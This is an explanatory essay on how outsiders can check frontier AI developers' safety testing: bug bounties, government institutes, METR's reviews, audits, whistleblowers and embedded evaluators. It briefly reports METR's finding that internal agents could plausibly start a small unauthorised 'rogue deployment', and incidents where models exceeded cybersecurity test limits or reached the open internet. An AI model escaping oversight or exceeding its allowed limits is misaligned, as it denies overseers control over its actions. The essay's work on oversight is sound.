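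Researchers may worry that a company will close their accounts or sue them for trying to make a model misbehave. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI permits and encourages responsible red-teaming by good-faith security researchers through its bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. This helps, but the company decides what the programme covers, and a psychologist studying emotional reliance on AI may not count as a security researcher.

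A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith testers even if the company disliked what they were testing for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends this protection, along with safeguards for whistleblowers, so that the public can learn more than developers choose to disclose. The report, which Governor Newsom requested, takes no position on any particular bill. The law would still need to define good faith, since someone planning an attack could also claim to be doing research.

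### Tests by government institutes

Government institutes can get access that the public can't, including to models before release and to versions with fewer safeguards. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, now cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes outside evaluators as crucial to trusted use of advanced AI and states the members' aim of building internationally recognised ways to measure it.

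OpenAI says that the American and British institutes' work on capability assessments and on safeguards against biological misuse led to concrete improvements in its systems. An institute can therefore evaluate a company's tests and also find weaknesses while the company still has time to fix them.

The public may never see the results of outside testing. OpenAI told the OECD that it reports the findings of government institutes, METR and Apollo in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which gives the company a lot of discretion over what to report. If neither the company nor the tester publishes the results, the risk has been tested but not reported.

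The institutes get their money from taxpayers rather than the companies, but they rely on the companies for early access to models where the law doesn't require it. A government that wants its own AI industry to succeed may also be reluctant to embarrass it.

### Reviews by invited outsiders

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives several reasons for using outside testers, including confirming the company's safety claims and protecting against blind spots. In an extensive review of gpt-oss-120b, METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and later checked how they had been handled.

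| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Carried out, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Extra tests and benchmarks | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may be the request for clear thresholds, which METR considered partly met.

Some of the changes improved the tests. METR had asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, the only biology test on which o3 had not beaten the experts. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. It also added laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes to its fine-tuning data to make the training more like the test.

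OpenAI set the limits of the review. It accepted only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned elicitation or additional tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days. The experiments covered two of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories, leaving out AI self-improvement. METR didn't judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It kept its conclusions, and its only material edit was to remove a comparison with an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper, because OpenAI considered drafts confidential. The comparison concerned METR's request for clear thresholds, the subject on which OpenAI had disclosed the least.

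In its 2023 framework, OpenAI said that qualified, independent third parties would audit the evaluations in its "Scorecard" by reproducing the findings or reviewing the methods. Its own Safety Advisory Group and leadership would decide how often. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises outside evaluation only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then "when available and feasible". It also renamed the Scorecard the Capabilities Reports, so a reader who searched later documents for the old name could miss the change.

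### A review the companies could not veto

METR got better terms in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

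The assessment covered whole companies and wasn't tied to a release, so it could include models that might never get a system card. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response.

The participating companies controlled what private information went into the report. A company could leave at any point before approving that information, and METR would not have revealed that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. If METR had published the list of participants at the start, readers could have seen whether any company withdrew.

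METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the project and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers have no particular reason to doubt them, but the absence of criticism in such a report doesn't show that a company has no problems.

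### Audits and whistleblowers

Auditing a developer's internal records is the most direct way to find out whether it ran tests that its system card leaves out. Evaluations of AI models usually leave logs that can be searched later, as Anthropic did with more than 141,000 of its own test runs. For each risk named in the developer's framework, an auditor could look for test runs on the model and compare them with the card. Planning documents and messages might also show why the developer didn't run a test.

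An audit is better at confirming that hidden results exist than at ruling them out, because a team may have stored its results elsewhere or deleted them. The auditor also has a reason not to look too hard if the company pays them and can choose another auditor next year.

Employees can tell an auditor where to look, or go to a journalist if there is no auditor. OpenAI staff may ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on a model's capabilities, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to investigate these reports and act on those that prove justified.

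Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's shorter testing times in 2025 came from insiders. But an employee may know only about one team's work, so "We never ran that test" might mean that nobody in the company ran it, or only that the employee's team didn't. Outsiders can also rarely check an anonymous account.

A written whistleblowing policy also offers limited protection if the company punishes people in other ways. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's policy reasonable, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but not everyone who might know about a missing test.

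### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator who sits in on test planning could see staff drop a risk from the list, a decision that an auditor arriving a year later might struggle to reconstruct. The evaluator could also follow a model from training into internal use, before any system card exists.

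There are small precedents for placing evaluators inside AI companies. METR's 2026 assessment drew on a red-teaming exercise by people embedded at Anthropic, which an Anthropic staff member had initiated, and METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Both projects were temporary and had specific aims. A permanent evaluator would have more time to learn how the company works, but also to become friends with the people they are supposed to check.

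How much the pledges are worth will depend on their terms. CNBC reported that nobody had decided who would pay for such placements. If each company pays its own evaluators and can end the arrangement without explanation, the evaluators will be in much the same position as METR in its pilot. They would be more independent if a shared fund paid them and companies had to announce when an evaluator left early.

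Evaluators would need access to the records of every test, including abandoned ones, and permission to publish at least a list of the risks the company has named but nobody has tested for. An evaluator who can't publish anything may still improve the company's tests, but outsiders would be no better able to tell whether a risk was never tested for or the test was just not reported.

### Security, secrecy and cost

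Companies have a serious security argument against giving more people access. Cybersecurity tests sometimes use models with lowered safeguards, so each additional partner is another place where a dangerous model could escape or be stolen. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. In another case, Anthropic's models reached the open internet after a misunderstanding with a partner.

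This is a reason to test in environments that the company and the evaluator have both checked, or to have evaluators work on the company's own systems. It does little to justify withholding a list of completed tests, because publishing one doesn't require giving anyone access to the model. OpenAI drew a similar lesson about testing from the August incidents and called for closer cooperation with outside evaluators.

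The details of elicitation can help competitors and attackers, and companies have an ordinary interest in keeping unfinished drafts private. An independent group can check those details in confidence, as Reed and colleagues propose. But the public then has to trust the group, so its contract should at least let it say when a company has refused to show it something important.

The staff time required is a stronger objection to deep reviews than to simple questions. METR thanked company staff for the "substantial effort" they had put into its 2026 pilot, and they could presumably have spent that time on safety work. OpenAI argues in its 2025 framework that frequent releases call for automated tests, with occasional deeper studies to check that those tests still work. Outside reviews could follow the same pattern, with a full audit every year or so and a short check at each release. The short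 check could be a yes-or-no answer on whether the company ran each test it had promised, which would not reveal details of pathogens or training methods.
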